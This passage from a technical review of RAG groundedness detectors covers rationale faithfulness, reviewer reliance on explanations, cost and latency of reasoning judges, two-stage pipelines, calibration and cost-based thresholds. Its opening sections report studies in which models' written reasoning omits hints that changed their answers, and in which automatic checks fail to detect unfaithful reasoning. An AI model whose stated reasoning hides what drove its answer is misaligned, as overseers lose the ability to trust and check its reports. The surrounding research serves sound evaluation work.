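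The test is of limited use for detectors with only two verdicts. If a source contradicts a claim, deleting the contradicting passage leaves the claim unsupported, so the correct verdict is "ungrounded" before and after the deletion. If the source never addressed the claim, there is no passage to delete. An operator can therefore use the test to check why a detector accepted an answer, but usually not why it flagged one.

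### Reasons that the explanation leaves out

A model can also leave out of its written reasoning something that influenced its answer. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 open-weight reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions and added hints, such as a suggestion of which answer was right. Young then checked how often the written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed the model's answer. The rate ranged from 39.7 percent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9 percent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. It also varied by kind of hint, and was only 53.9 percent for suggested answers.

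In a keyword count, acknowledgments appeared in about 87.5 percent of the models' thinking texts but only 28.6 percent of their final answers. Young suggests that the models systematically suppress the acknowledgment. A simpler explanation is that final answers are shorter and nobody asked the models to list their influences. Either way, a reviewer who sees only a short rationale may miss an influence that the full reasoning would reveal.

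Angdembay, Aryal and Rahimi (2026), in *Two Regimes of Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness*, tested whether software could identify unfaithful explanations among 1,303 pieces of reasoning from four models. Human annotators had marked 340 of them as unfaithful, and 233 of those (69 percent) led to wrong answers. By these counts, the reasoning was unfaithful for 45 percent of wrong answers and 14 percent of right ones.

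The researchers tried several automatic measures and a judge, GPT-4o mini, which read the question and the reasoning. When the answer was right, the best measures had AUROCs of 0.63 to 0.67, and the judge's was 0.83. When the answer was wrong, no measure did detectably better than chance, and the judge's AUROC fell to 0.68. Automatic checks therefore work worst on wrong answers, where most of the unfaithful reasoning occurs. The questions came from tests of logic, mathematics and knowledge, and nobody seems to have repeated the experiment with groundedness detectors. If the pattern carries over, a detector's wrong verdicts will often come with misleading rationales that automatic checks can't reliably identify.

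One of the measures removes steps from the written reasoning and assumes that the answer will depend on those steps if the reasoning is faithful. Its AUROC was 0.35, meaning it tended to rate unfaithful reasoning as more faithful than genuine reasoning. Angdembay and colleagues suggest that a model that has solved a problem can reconstruct a missing step, while a made-up justification works only when complete. Deleting evidence from the source is a better test in this respect, because a model can't reconstruct a missing fact unless another passage implies it or the model remembers it from training.

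### What explanations do to reviewers

An unfaithful rationale could still be useful if it helped people tell right verdicts from wrong ones. *Justified or Just Convincing?* (2026) proposes measuring explanations by this standard. It cites several studies in which explanations made people agree with a model more often, whether or not the model was right.

Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *To Believe or Not To Believe*, ran an experiment close to the work of checking RAG answers. They asked 162 people to judge 15 details that an AI had supposedly extracted from three science articles, such as the location of a study or its main finding. On average, 30 percent of the details were wrong. One group could read the full article, another saw the three most relevant paragraphs, and a third saw only an explanation written by a language model. The last two rows are calculated from the published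 averages, so they are approximate:

| | Full article | Three paragraphs | Written explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds per correct judgment | 45.8 | 33.0 | 25.4 |
| Share of answers accepted | 71.5% | 64.7% | 86.5% |
| Share of judgments that were right | 85.7% | 83.1% | 80.8% |
| Correct answers accepted | 91% | 84% | 98% |
| Wrong answers caught | 74% | 81% | 40% |

Explanations made reviewers faster, and the difference in overall accuracy was not statistically significant. But reviewers with explanations caught only about half as many errors as the other groups. Most of this gap doesn't show up in overall accuracy because 70 percent of the answers were correct. Balanced accuracy was about 82 percent for reviewers with the article or the paragraphs and 69 percent for those with the explanation.

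This experiment tested a worst case for explanations, though. The researchers told the language model to justify every answer, including the wrong ones, but told participants that another AI would check whether the answer was correct. The explanations therefore resemble those of a detector that has wrongly accepted an answer. The experiment doesn't show what happens when a detector correctly flags an error and explains it. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* cites another study with a similar result, in which readers did worse with a convincing but wrong explanation than with no help, and retrieved passages were the safer aid.

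Explanations can also help people resist a wrong answer. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants answered questions from the LSAT, the American law school admission test, with an AI's help. Those who saw the AI's explanation as well as its answer recovered from its mistakes 47.5 percent of the time, compared with 27.5 percent for those who saw only the answer. They also agreed with its correct answers more often, 89.2 percent of the time compared with 62.5 percent. Explanations may have helped here because an LSAT question contains everything needed to check the argument, whereas the explanation group in the experiment by Irons and colleagues had no article to check against.

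Kamei, Sakata and colleagues (2026), in *The Performance-Perception Gap in Hallucination-Risk Visualization*, tested written explanations of actual flags. Twelve people answered quiz questions using AI answers about a fictional company, and they could open the source documents at any time. With no highlighting, they answered 78.1 percent of the questions correctly. Highlighting the flagged sentences in one color raised this to 84.4 percent, and using different colors for contradictions and additions raised it to 87.5 percent. When written explanations were added, the score was 86.9 percent, but participants ranked that version most useful.

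The participants also opened the source less often when they had explanations, about 9 times per 20 answers instead of 12. With so few participants, this difference may be due to chance, and the experiment can't rule out a modest benefit from explanations. The detector was also unusually accurate. It flagged all 104 ungrounded sentences and only 19 of the 501 grounded ones, so there were few wrong verdicts for an explanation to justify.

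In a separate trial with the two-color display, Kamei and colleagues reversed the labels for half of the answers. Participants got 78.6 percent of the questions right when the labels were reversed and 90.0 percent when they were not. The two halves contained different questions, so the comparison is rough, but wrong highlighting seems to remove most of the benefit. A missed error may be especially harmful because, as *SpanUQ* (2026) points out, readers may assume that someone has checked the unhighlighted text.

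These experiments support showing reviewers the flagged words next to the relevant source passage, with the explanation as a supplement. A link to the source may not be enough, since *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that few people open such links.

### Computation and waiting time

Microsoft warns users of its detector that reasoning takes longer and costs extra, and it recommends the faster mode for live applications. Reasoning increases a judge's computation and running time by different proportions.

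*Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges* (Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) measured the computation used by three Qwen3 models, with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters, with reasoning on and off. The test was RewardBench, in which a judge picks the better of two responses to a request, so it measures preference judgments rather than groundedness.

Reasoning raised the largest model's average accuracy by 10.5 points, from 79.1 to 89.7 percent, and used 1.82 times as much computation. Using seven worked examples in the prompt instead of reasoning raised accuracy by 4.5 points and used 8.16 times as much computation. The two smaller models also gained about 10 points from reasoning, although the smallest used 2.2 times as much computation.

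Including the worked examples takes a lot of compute because the model processes all seven again for each judgment. Operators could often avoid much of this computation by processing the fixed part of the prompt once and reusing the result, so the comparison is less favourable to reasoning than it looks.

Almost all of the 4-billion-parameter model's gain came from two of the four categories, difficult conversations and reasoning problems. On safety questions, a written rubric was more accurate than reasoning (95.3 percent against 87.7) and used less computation. Checking groundedness is perhaps more like judging safety, which means applying a fixed policy, than like choosing the better conversation. An operator should probably try defining "grounded" more clearly in the prompt before adding reasoning.

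A modest increase in computation can still cause a long wait, because a model reads a whole prompt at once but writes its reasoning token by token. Suppose a judge reads 1,000 tokens in 50 milliseconds, then writes 300 tokens of reasoning at 100 tokens a second. The reasoning increases computation by roughly 30 percent, from 1,000 tokens processed to 1,300, but the judge takes about 60 times as long, 3.05 seconds instead of 0.05.

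*Grounding Probes* (Rathmayr, Kovács and Recski, 2026) measured the speed of several non-reasoning detectors on 2,700 answers from RAGTruth. It also introduced a detector in which a language model reads the source, question and answer without writing anything, and a simple classifier turns the model's internal state into a score.

| Detector | Milliseconds per answer | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| LettuceDetect, base | 53 | 0.840 |
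| LettuceDetect, large | 81 | 0.864 |
| Grounding probe, 3 billion parameters | 60 | 0.879 |
| Grounding probe, 14 billion parameters | 198 | 0.894 |
| The same 3-billion-parameter model, asked for a yes or no | 41 (different machine) | 0.661 |
| MiniCheck, 0.8 billion parameters | 131 (much older processor) | 0.663 |

The probe did much better than the same model did when asked directly, although the researchers tried only one prompt. The probes also had the advantage of being trained on RAGTruth, as LettuceDetect was. Averaging the scores of the larger LettuceDetect and the largest probe raised the AUROC to 0.924.

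Comparable timings for reasoning judges are hard to find, and the nearest figures come from computer security. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026), a language model examined alerts that simpler detectors had raised. Each call took 0.9 seconds and cost $0.0008 with a light model, or 6.1 seconds and $0.009 with Gemini 4. A groundedness judge may have more to read, but a few seconds per answer is a reasonable guess. At $0.009 a call, checking a million answers would cost $9,000.

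### A fast check followed by a slow one

The security system keeps its costs low by sending only 85 of about 422,500 daily events to the language model. A groundedness checker can work in the same way. Suppose a fast detector takes 50 milliseconds on every answer and flags 15 percent of them, and a reasoning judge then spends 3 seconds on each flagged answer. The average time is:

50 + 0.15 × 3,000 = 500 milliseconds

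The average wait of 500 milliseconds is about a sixth of the time needed to run the reasoning judge on everything. The wait is 50 milliseconds for 85 percent of answers and just over 3 seconds for the rest.

The reasoning judge can clear answers that the fast detector wrongly flagged, but it never sees the ungrounded answers that the fast detector let through. The threshold of the fast detector therefore limits how many errors the whole system can catch. In this invented example, 50 of 1,000 answers are ungrounded, and the reasoning judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 0.90 on the answers it receives:

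| Fast detector's setting | Flagged at first (errors + false alarms) | Still flagged after reasoning | Precision at the end | Errors missed | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 30 + 30 | 27 + 3 | 90% | 23 | 230 ms |
| Medium | 40 + 110 | 36 + 11 | 77% | 14 | 500 ms |
| Strict | 50 + 250 | 45 + 25 | 64% | 5 | 950 ms |

With the lenient setting, even a perfect reasoning judge would miss 20 errors because the fast detector does not flag them. The system's overall sensitivity is the product of the two stages' sensitivities, here 0.60 × 0.90 = 0.54. With the strict setting, the fast detector raises 250 false alarms, but the reasoning judge removes 225 of them. The first stage should therefore have high sensitivity, even if it raises many false alarms, as long as the operator can afford the extra calls to the judge.

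The strict setting also does better than the reasoning judge alone, which would catch the same 45 errors but raise 95 false alarms. The strict setting raises fewer because it flags only answers that fail both checks. Real systems will gain less, because when one detector misjudges an answer, the other is more likely to misjudge it too. To find the second judge's real specificity, an operator has to test it on answers that the first detector has wrongly flagged, not on ordinary traffic.

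*MAM-AI* (2026) used two stages in this way to evaluate 2,989 answers from a medical assistant. The first detector, Lynx-70B, caught almost every hallucination, but its precision was only 0.36 to 0.57, partly because it flagged refusals and incomplete answers. GPT-5 then reread each flagged answer, categorized the problem, and kept only contradictions and unsupported additions. The aim was not speed, since Lynx is itself a large model that writes out its reasoning.

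Other ways of dividing the work have been less successful. *HalluScan* (2026) predicts each case's risk from the question, source and answer, then chooses a cheap or an expensive detector. This cut the cost by a factor of about 1.7, but AUROC fell from 0.688 to 0.634. Rathmayr and colleagues ran their probe only on cases where LettuceDetect's score was uncertain, and used the probe's score for those cases instead. AUROC rose by 2 to 3 points, but the best achievable F1 fell by 3 to 4 points because no single threshold suited a mixture of scores from two detectors. A two-stage system can avoid this problem by giving each detector its own threshold.

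The second judge should probably not be given the first judge's verdict. *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (2026) had GPT-4.1 reclassify 222 commercial messages that an earlier model had labelled wrongly. It corrected 21.6 percent of the errors without the earlier label but only 11.3 percent with it. In a groundedness checker, the same bias would lead the reasoning judge to confirm false alarms and write a rationale for each one.

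The flags also don't show how many errors the fast detector has missed. An operator can estimate this by sending a random sample of the unflagged answers to the reasoning judge or to a person. With the medium setting, having the judge check 1% of these answers would add about 26 milliseconds to the average time.

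## Does a score of 0.8 mean 80 percent, and does reasoning change that?

A score of 0.8 often doesn't mean that an answer has an 80 percent chance of being ungrounded. The detector can still be useful, because flagging the right answers only requires ungrounded answers to score higher than grounded ones. But some decisions need a real probability. If a detector is calibrated and 1,000 unflagged answers have an average score of 0.03, about 30 of them should be ungrounded. Written reasoning can make calibration better or worse, depending largely on where the score comes from.

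### Measuring calibration

A detector is perfectly calibrated if this holds for every score *s* that it gives:

P(ungrounded | score = *s*) = *s*

Most research on language models instead studies how confident a model is in its own answer. *Reasoning about Uncertainty* (Mei, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) calls a model calibrated if, for example, it is right 80 percent of the time when it is 80 percent confident. If a judge is 90 percent confident in its verdict, its score is 0.9 when the verdict is "ungrounded" and 0.1 when the verdict is "grounded."

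The Brier score is the average squared difference between the score and the outcome, which is 1 for an ungrounded answer and 0 for a grounded one:

Brier score = (1 / *N*) × Σ (score − outcome)²

Expected calibration error (ECE) sorts the answers into bins by score. In each bin, it compares the average score with the share of answers that are ungrounded, then averages these gaps, weighted by the number of answers *n* in each bin:

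ECE = Σ (*n* / *N*) × |average score − share ungrounded|

Lower is better for both. Suppose two detectors score the same ten answers:

| Answers | In fact | Detector A | Squared error | Detector B | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–3 | Ungrounded | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 4–5 | Grounded | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.7 | 0.49 |
| 6 | Ungrounded | 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.9 | 0.01 |
| 7–10 | Grounded | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.7 | 0.49 |

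Detector A gives five answers a score of 0.9, but only three of them (60 percent) are ungrounded, a gap of 0.3. It gives the other five a score of 0.1, and one of them (20 percent) is ungrounded, a gap of 0.1. Its ECE is therefore 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.20. The squared errors add up to 2.5, so its Brier score is 0.25. A detector that gave every answer a score of 0.4, the base rate, would have a slightly better Brier score of 0.24, even though A's verdicts are right seven times out of ten.

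Detector B scores every ungrounded answer higher than every grounded one, so its AUROC is 1, compared with 0.71 for A. But its ECE is 0.4 × 0.1 + 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.46 and its Brier score is 0.30, both worse than A's. B would flag all ten answers at a threshold of 0.5 but make no mistakes at 0.8.

Applying any strictly increasing function to the scores leaves the AUROC unchanged but can change the calibration. For example, squaring B's scores turns 0.9 into 0.81 and 0.7 into 0.49, which lowers the ECE to 0.37.

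A detector can also be well calibrated but unable to tell answers apart. If it gives every answer in this set a score of 0.4, its ECE is 0. *HalluScan* found a real case that comes close. After a correction to its scores, the best-calibrated method had an ECE of 0.083, but its AUROC was 0.527, hardly better than guessing. Another method had a higher AUROC, 0.638, but its ECE was 0.372. Most of its scores were between 0.05 and 0.20, and the answers in that range were hallucinated 39 to 69 percent of the time.

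### Temperature and Platt scaling

If a detector ranks answers well but has poor calibration, an operator can often correct the scores with labelled examples. The two simplest methods start by converting each score to log-odds:

*z* = ln(score / (1 − score))

Temperature scaling divides the log-odds by a number *T* and converts the result back:

new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*/*T*))

A value of *T* above 1 moves every score towards 0.5, which corrects overconfidence, and a value below 1 moves scores towards 0 and 1. Platt scaling has two parameters, a slope *a* and a shift *b*:

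new score = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*a* × *z* + *b*)))

In both methods, software chooses the parameters that make the observed labels most probable. For detector A, the results are:

| Method | Scores | ECE | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
| Temperature scaling (*T* = 2.6) | 0.7 and 0.3 | 0.10 | 0.21 |
| Platt scaling (*a* = 0.41, *b* = −0.49) | 0.6 and 0.2 | 0.00 | 0.20 |

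Temperature scaling makes A's scores less extreme but doesn't stop them from being too high on average. A's average score is 0.5 both before and after scaling, although only 40 percent of the answers are ungrounded. Platt scaling can correct this because *b* shifts all the scores in one direction. The remaining Brier score of 0.20 comes from grounded and ungrounded answers that received the same score, which no rescaling can separate.

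The ECE of zero overstates how good the calibration is, because the parameters were fitted and tested on the same ten answers. An operator should test on separate examples, and may have to fit the parameters again for a new domain. As long as *T* and *a* are positive, neither method changes the ranking of the answers. Temperature scaling also leaves a score of 0.5 unchanged, so it changes no verdicts when the threshold is 0.5.

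### Four ways to get a score

A classifier's output is often well calibrated on text like its training data, because training usually minimizes log loss, a penalty that is lowest on average when the output equals the true probability. *KG-Guard* (2026), a classifier that checks answers drawn from databases of linked facts, had an ECE between 0.023 and 0.084 on three datasets without recalibration. A classifier trained for a different task can be much less well calibrated. For example, the entailment score in *HalluScan* had an ECE of 0.368.

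A general language model can supply a first-token probability. *Auditing the Judge* (2026) uses essentially the same formula as Granite Guardian. It notes that keeping only the printed verdict loses most of the ranking information, since probabilities of 0.55 and 0.95 both produce a "yes". According to Mei and colleagues, these probabilities can be well calibrated after a model's initial training on text, but later training on human feedback makes their calibration worse, because its objective doesn't reward accurate probabilities.

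The operator can also ask the judge to state its confidence in words or as a number. This works with any model, including those whose providers hide token probabilities, but models tend to choose the same few high values. In *Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence* (Yoon, Kim and colleagues, 2025), Qwen2.5-32B answered a set of trivia questions and rated its confidence on a ten-level scale. It chose one of the top two levels more than 80 percent of the time, but only 72 percent of its answers were right.

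The last option is to run the judge several times, with some randomness in its choice of words, and count the verdicts. If seven of ten runs return "ungrounded", the score is 0.7. This doesn't require token probabilities either, but ten runs use about ten times as much computation and allow only 11 different scores. A score of exactly 0 or 1 has infinite log-odds, so temperature and Platt scaling can't make it less extreme unless it is first adjusted slightly.

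Running a non-reasoning judge repeatedly adds little, because each run draws its verdict from the same first-token probabilities. The share of "ungrounded" verdicts only roughly estimates a probability that the software could read directly. A reasoning judge can produce different arguments on different runs, so its share of "ungrounded" verdicts contains information that no single run provides.

### Why the verdict looks certain after an argument

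Suppose a reasoning judge checks the shop's reply that wrongly promises free shipping on the blue kettle, and it applies the words "after discounts" correctly in seven runs out of ten and overlooks them in three. In a correct run, the judge has just written that the source contradicts the claim, so the probability that the next word is "ungrounded" is perhaps 0.99. In a run that overlooked the discount, the judge has just written that the source supports the claim, and the probability of "ungrounded" is perhaps 0.01.

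Neither number reflects the fact that the judge reaches this verdict only 70 percent of the time. The uncertainty is in which argument the judge writes, and by the time it reaches the verdict, the argument is already there. With *r* for the written reasoning:

P(verdict "ungrounded") = Σ P(*r*) × P(verdict "ungrounded" | *r*)

A single run shows only one value of the last term, usually close to 0 or 1. Averaging over the ten runs gives 0.7 × 0.99 + 0.3 × 0.01 = 0.70, and so does counting the verdicts. The result is still only the judge's probability of giving that verdict. If the judge overlooked the discount in all ten runs, the verdicts would all agree and the score would be 0.

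Wang, Zhang and Choi (2025), in *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution*, measured this effect in judges of general answer quality, using the probabilities that a judge assigned to each possible rating. When GPT-4o rated single responses on the RewardBench test, the standard deviation of this distribution was 0.103 without reasoning and 0.039 with it, on a scale from 0 to 1. Reasoning narrowed the spread in all 12 combinations of model, test and rating method.

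The narrower spread could also make the judges less accurate. Wang and colleagues compared taking the most probable rating with averaging all the ratings, weighted by their probabilities. With Llama-3.1-8B, dropping the reasoning raised accuracy from 69.6 to 72.2 percent for the most probable rating, and from 72.7 to 79.3 percent for the average. However, the small models usually did better with reasoning when they chose directly between two responses.

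Welch, Konuk and Smith (2026), in *The Cost of Reasoning*, tested the explanation more directly on models that answer questions about images. They took 3,900 written arguments that mentioned the model's final answer, masked every mention, and recalculated the probability of that answer. They then measured how well the probabilities separated right answers from wrong ones, where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. The score was 0.498 without reasoning, 0.141 with reasoning, and 0.475 with reasoning after masking. Masking the same number of random words raised the 0.141 only to 0.210, so most of the drop seems to come from the model having already written its answer. Longer arguments tended to go with lower confidence, so length doesn't explain the drop.

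Their study also compared the calibration of three measures in 16 combinations of model and dataset. These were the probability of the answer's words, the probability of "yes" when the model had to say whether its answer was correct, and agreement across ten runs. Without reasoning, the probability of the answer's words had the lowest ECE in 13 of the 16 settings. With reasoning, agreement had the lowest in 13 of 16. The table gives the ECE for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B:

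| Dataset | Answer probability, no reasoning | Answer probability, reasoning | Agreement, no reasoning | Agreement, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pet breeds | 0.061 | 0.170 | 0.143 | 0.103 |
| General knowledge (OK-VQA) | 0.199 | 0.270 | 0.227 | 0.217 |
| Expert questions (MMMU-Pro) | 0.485 | 0.525 | 0.528 | 0.336 |
| Visual mathematics (MathVista) | 0.214 | 0.224 | 0.242 | 0.135 |

Reasoning improved the calibration of agreement in all 16 settings but worsened the calibration of the answer probability in 13. The option that takes the least compute is the answer probability from a single run without reasoning. The published figures show that agreement with reasoning had a lower ECE than this in only eight of the 16 settings. Six of those eight were on expert and mathematical questions, where reasoning also tended to improve accuracy. On pet breeds and general knowledge, the single run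 without reasoning was better calibrated in six of eight settings. If groundedness judges behave similarly, repeated reasoning would be worth the extra compute mainly for claims that need calculation or several connected facts.

### Does longer reasoning cause overconfidence?

Two studies from 2025 found that longer reasoning raises overconfidence. Mei and colleagues asked four reasoning models to answer questions and state their confidence, which was often above 85 percent even when the answer was wrong. They also varied the amount of reasoning for OpenAI's o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. More reasoning improved both accuracy and calibration on average, but on SimpleQA, a set of difficult factual questions, accuracy hardly rose and expected calibration error (ECE) increased.

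They then looked only at questions that the models had answered wrongly at every level of reasoning. Going from the lowest level to the highest raised the ECE by 7 percentage points for o3-mini and 2 points for Claude. This is less bad than it sounds, because when every answer is wrong, the ECE is just the average confidence. A model that became more confident about everything, including its many right answers, would show the same increase.

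Lacombe, Wu and Dilworth (2025), in *Don't Think Twice! Over-Reasoning Impairs Confidence Calibration*, gave Gemini 2.5 Flash increasing budgets for reasoning. The model guessed how much confidence scientists had assigned to statements in United Nations climate reports and how experts had classified possible causes of cancer. Larger budgets made it overestimate the experts' confidence. The model was not asked how likely its own answers were to be right, so the study provides little evidence about whether a judge's scores match its error rate.

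Yoon and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They compared six reasoning models with ordinary models from the same families, using confidence stated in words, and the reasoning models were better calibrated in 33 of 36 settings. Higher accuracy doesn't fully explain this. On one set of factual questions, the reasoning version of GLM-4 was right less often than the ordinary version (57 percent against 64) but had a lower ECE (0.209 against 0.246).

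The count of 33 may be inaccurate because the published results for Qwen3-32B in its reasoning mode are identical to those for another model, QwQ, in all 16 figures that the two main tables give for each. One set is probably a copying mistake. This matters because Qwen3 was the only model in the comparison that the researchers could test with reasoning on and off.

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study compared. The ordinary models in the study by Yoon and colleagues also had to write out their steps before answering, so the study compared two kinds of reasoning. The ordinary models mostly argued straight towards an answer, while the reasoning models considered alternatives, checked themselves and sometimes changed direction. In one example, a model first answered "Cleisthenes". Its confidence fell while it considered Pericles and rose again after it rejected him.

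To test whether these detours mattered, the researchers removed them from one model's reasoning and left only the steps that supported its answer. On trivia questions, the ECE rose from 0.042 to 0.161, about the same as with no reasoning at all (0.150). They also gave ordinary models three examples of the more exploratory style. GLM-4's ECE fell from 0.150 to 0.029, while its accuracy rose only from 78.3 to 80.0 percent. This is better evidence than the count of 33 because the model stayed the same.

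Straight-line reasoning may even make a model's probabilities worse. On the harder set of factual questions, the ordinary models' Brier scores were best before the models had written anything and worse by the end. That fits the results of Wang and colleagues and Welch and colleagues, who prompted most of their models to explain themselves briefly. But the kind of reasoning can't be the whole explanation, because Welch and colleagues also tested a model trained to reason at length, and its answer probabilities were even less useful.

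The kind of score seems to matter when a judge reasons before answering. A confidence stated in words comes after the reasoning, so it can reflect any reasons for doubt written there. The probability of the final answer mostly reflects how predictable that answer is from the conclusion just before it.

When Yoon and colleagues forced models to reason longer by adding the word "Wait", calibration didn't reliably improve. This is compatible with Mei and colleagues' finding that extra reasoning helped calibration when it raised accuracy and could harm it when it didn't. Higher accuracy can lower ECE even if a model gets no better at recognizing its own mistakes. For example, a model that always states 95 percent confidence has an ECE of 0.25 when it is right 70 percent of the time and 0.15 when it is right 80 percent of the time.

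Asking a model to check its reasoning for flaws can also help. Mei and colleagues gave the finished reasoning to a fresh copy of the model and told it to find flaws before stating a confidence. This improved calibration for o3-mini and DeepSeek-R1 but made Claude 3.7 Sonnet more overconfident, so an operator would have to test the method on the model they use.

### What is known about groundedness judges

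The models in these comparisons judged preferences, answered questions about images, answered questions from memory, or guessed experts' opinions. None of them judged groundedness. No published study seems to have measured the calibration of the same groundedness judge with and without written reasoning. The closest evidence comes from judges tested only with reasoning or only without it.

*Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) tested a commercial model that returns probabilities without writing text and that its developer trained specifically for calibration. On groundedness data from RAGTruth, LLM-AggreFact and SummEdits, its ECE was between 0.066 and 0.116, so its scores were off by roughly 7 to 12 percentage points on average. That is fairly good for a model that wasn't trained on those datasets. Across benchmarks for ten kinds of misbehavior, its median ECE was 0.168, compared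 with a baseline of 0.074, which is apparently the error that small samples would produce by chance. Guo and colleagues attribute the excess to average scores that didn't match each benchmark's base rate. Platt scaling can correct this kind of error because it can shift all the scores up or down.

Good calibration on average can also hide a group of cases with badly misleading scores. Xu (2026), in *Cherry-pick Override*, used a panel of three language models to check claims against supplied evidence. The panel could return "supports", "refutes", "conflicting" or "not enough evidence". On 100 claims with clear evidence, its ECE was 0.07. On 150 claims with conflicting evidence, it wrongly chose one side 28 times. Its average confidence in those wrong verdicts was 0.90, almost the same as in its correct verdicts (0.93). According to the evidence in one case, face masks don't cause a lack of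 oxygen in healthy people, with a qualification for patients with lung disease who wear N-95 masks for long periods. The panel returned "refutes" with a confidence of 0.96.

In a follow-up with newer models, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra wrongly chose one side on 44 claims with conflicting evidence. When Xu showed it the same evidence again and asked only whether there was material support on both sides, it identified the conflict in 29 of them, so its verdicts often failed to reflect conflicts it could detect. Xu also looked for the missing doubt in the probabilities of the verdict token, but reports that this failed because the token only copied a decision the model had already made in prose. Welch and colleagues found the same difficulty with images, but Xu's task is much closer to groundedness detection.

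Researchers usually validate judges by measuring agreement with people, which doesn't test calibration. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) compared three judges with RAGTruth's labels and found Cohen's kappas of 0.317, 0.203 and 0.029, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The judges passed only 25.6, 21.6 and 2.3 percent of the answers that the annotators had considered clean. Some of the extra flags may be correct, since the annotators seem to have missed many errors, but the judges also disagreed considerably with one another.

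Hauck, Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (*Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, 2026) used a reasoning judge to evaluate a German question-answering system. The system answered 585 questions about the fictional world of a role-playing game, using passages from the game's sourcebooks. The judge, a 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, was given the correct answer and the source passage and rated each response from 1 to 5. One of the researchers then rated 50 responses by hand. These ratings matched the judge's exactly in 66 percent of cases and were within one point in 90 percent.

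In that check, the judge gave the lowest rating to 17 of the 50 responses. The researcher agreed on 12 of them but gave four others a 3 or a 4. Hauck and colleagues conclude that the judge is too harsh on answers it treats as hallucinated, including one that quoted the source exactly. They consider the ratings good enough to rank systems but not to distinguish systems with nearly equal averages.

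But the check can't show how far to trust any particular rating, because the ratings aren't probabilities. Suppose two judges both match the human rating 66 percent of the time, but one reports 95 percent confidence in every rating and the other reports 66 percent. The first has an ECE of 0.29 and the second, 0.

Testing calibration would also take more labels. If Hauck and colleagues had obtained confidence scores for their 50 responses and divided them evenly into ten bins, each bin would contain five. In a bin where the true rate is 80 percent, the observed rate would typically be off by about 18 percentage points by chance. Reducing that to 5 points would take 64 labelled responses in the bin.

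## How should the threshold be set, and does it hold in a new domain?

A calibrated score gives the probability that an answer is ungrounded. Whether to flag the answer also depends on how much harm each kind of mistake does. Lowering the threshold keeps more ungrounded answers from reaching the user but also withholds more good ones.

### The cost rule

Suppose an answer has a calibrated score of *p*. If the operator lets it through, it is ungrounded with probability *p*, so the expected cost is *p* × C_miss, where C_miss is the cost of a missed error. If the operator flags it, the flag is a false alarm with probability 1 − *p*, so the expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_false. Flagging is cheaper when:

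(1 − *p*) × C_false < *p* × C_miss

Adding *p* × C_false to both sides and dividing by the sum of the two costs gives the rule:

flag if *p* > C_false / (C_false + C_miss)

At the shop that sells the blue kettle, when the detector flags a good reply from the customer-support chatbot, the customer waits for an employee, which costs the shop $2. A wrong reply that gets through costs $8 on average in refunds and complaints. The detector should therefore flag replies whose probability of being wrong is above a threshold of 2 / (2 + 8) = 0.2.

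Among 100 replies with a score of 0.3, 30 are ungrounded. Letting them all through costs 30 × $8 = $240, and flagging them all costs 70 × $2 = $140. Among 100 replies with a score of 0.1, letting them all through costs $80 and flagging them all costs $180. At a score of 0.2, both choices cost $160.

The threshold depends only on how harmful a miss is relative to a false alarm. If they are equally harmful, the threshold is 0.5, and if a miss is nine times as harmful, it is 0.1. Few operators can put an exact figure on the harm of misleading a customer, but a rough ratio is often enough, because a small error in the threshold affects only answers for which flagging and not flagging have nearly the same expected harm.

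The rule assumes that a correct flag costs nothing, but an employee has to answer the customer whether or not the flag is right. Preventing an $8 mistake therefore costs $2 and saves a net $6, which raises the threshold to 2 / (2 + 6) = 0.25. In a two-stage system, a first-stage flag only sends the reply to a second, reasoning judge for about a cent, so the threshold falls almost to zero and the first stage should flag readily.

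The rule also helps with detectors that return only a verdict. At a base rate of 5 percent, only 30 percent of the flags from the first section's example detector are right, but that is still above the shop's threshold of 20 percent. Per 1,000 replies, the 40 correct flags save $320 and the 95 false alarms cost $190. If a miss cost only twice as much as a false alarm, the correct flags would save $160, less than the false alarms cost, and the shop would do better without the detector.

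### When the base rate changes

The cost rule has no term for the base rate of grounded claims because a calibrated score already reflects it. But the score reflects the base rate in the data used for training or recalibration, and developers often balance these data. For example, half of the claims used to train HalluGuard were grounded, while the share in a live service may be 95 percent.

Suppose a score of 0.8 was accurate on balanced data. The odds that such an answer is ungrounded were 4 to 1. Grounded and ungrounded answers were equally common, so this score must be four times as common among the ungrounded ones. In a service where 5 percent of answers are ungrounded, the odds before looking at the score are 1 to 19. Multiplying by four gives 4 to 19, a probability of 4/23, or about 0.17. In general, with *b* for the base rate:

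new odds = old odds × [*b*_new / (1 − *b*_new)] / [*b*_old / (1 − *b*_old)]

The table applies this to a detector calibrated on balanced data. The last column gives the uncorrected score at which the shop should start flagging.

| Share ungrounded in service | What a score of 0.8 becomes | Uncorrected score equal to a true 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| 20% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5% | 0.17 | 0.83 |
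| 1% | 0.04 | 0.96 |

At a base rate of 5 percent, the shop should let through an answer with an uncorrected score of 0.8. If it applied the threshold of 0.2 to uncorrected scores, it would flag answers with a true probability as low as 1.3 percent. Flagging 100 answers at that probability would cost about $197 in false alarms and save about $10.

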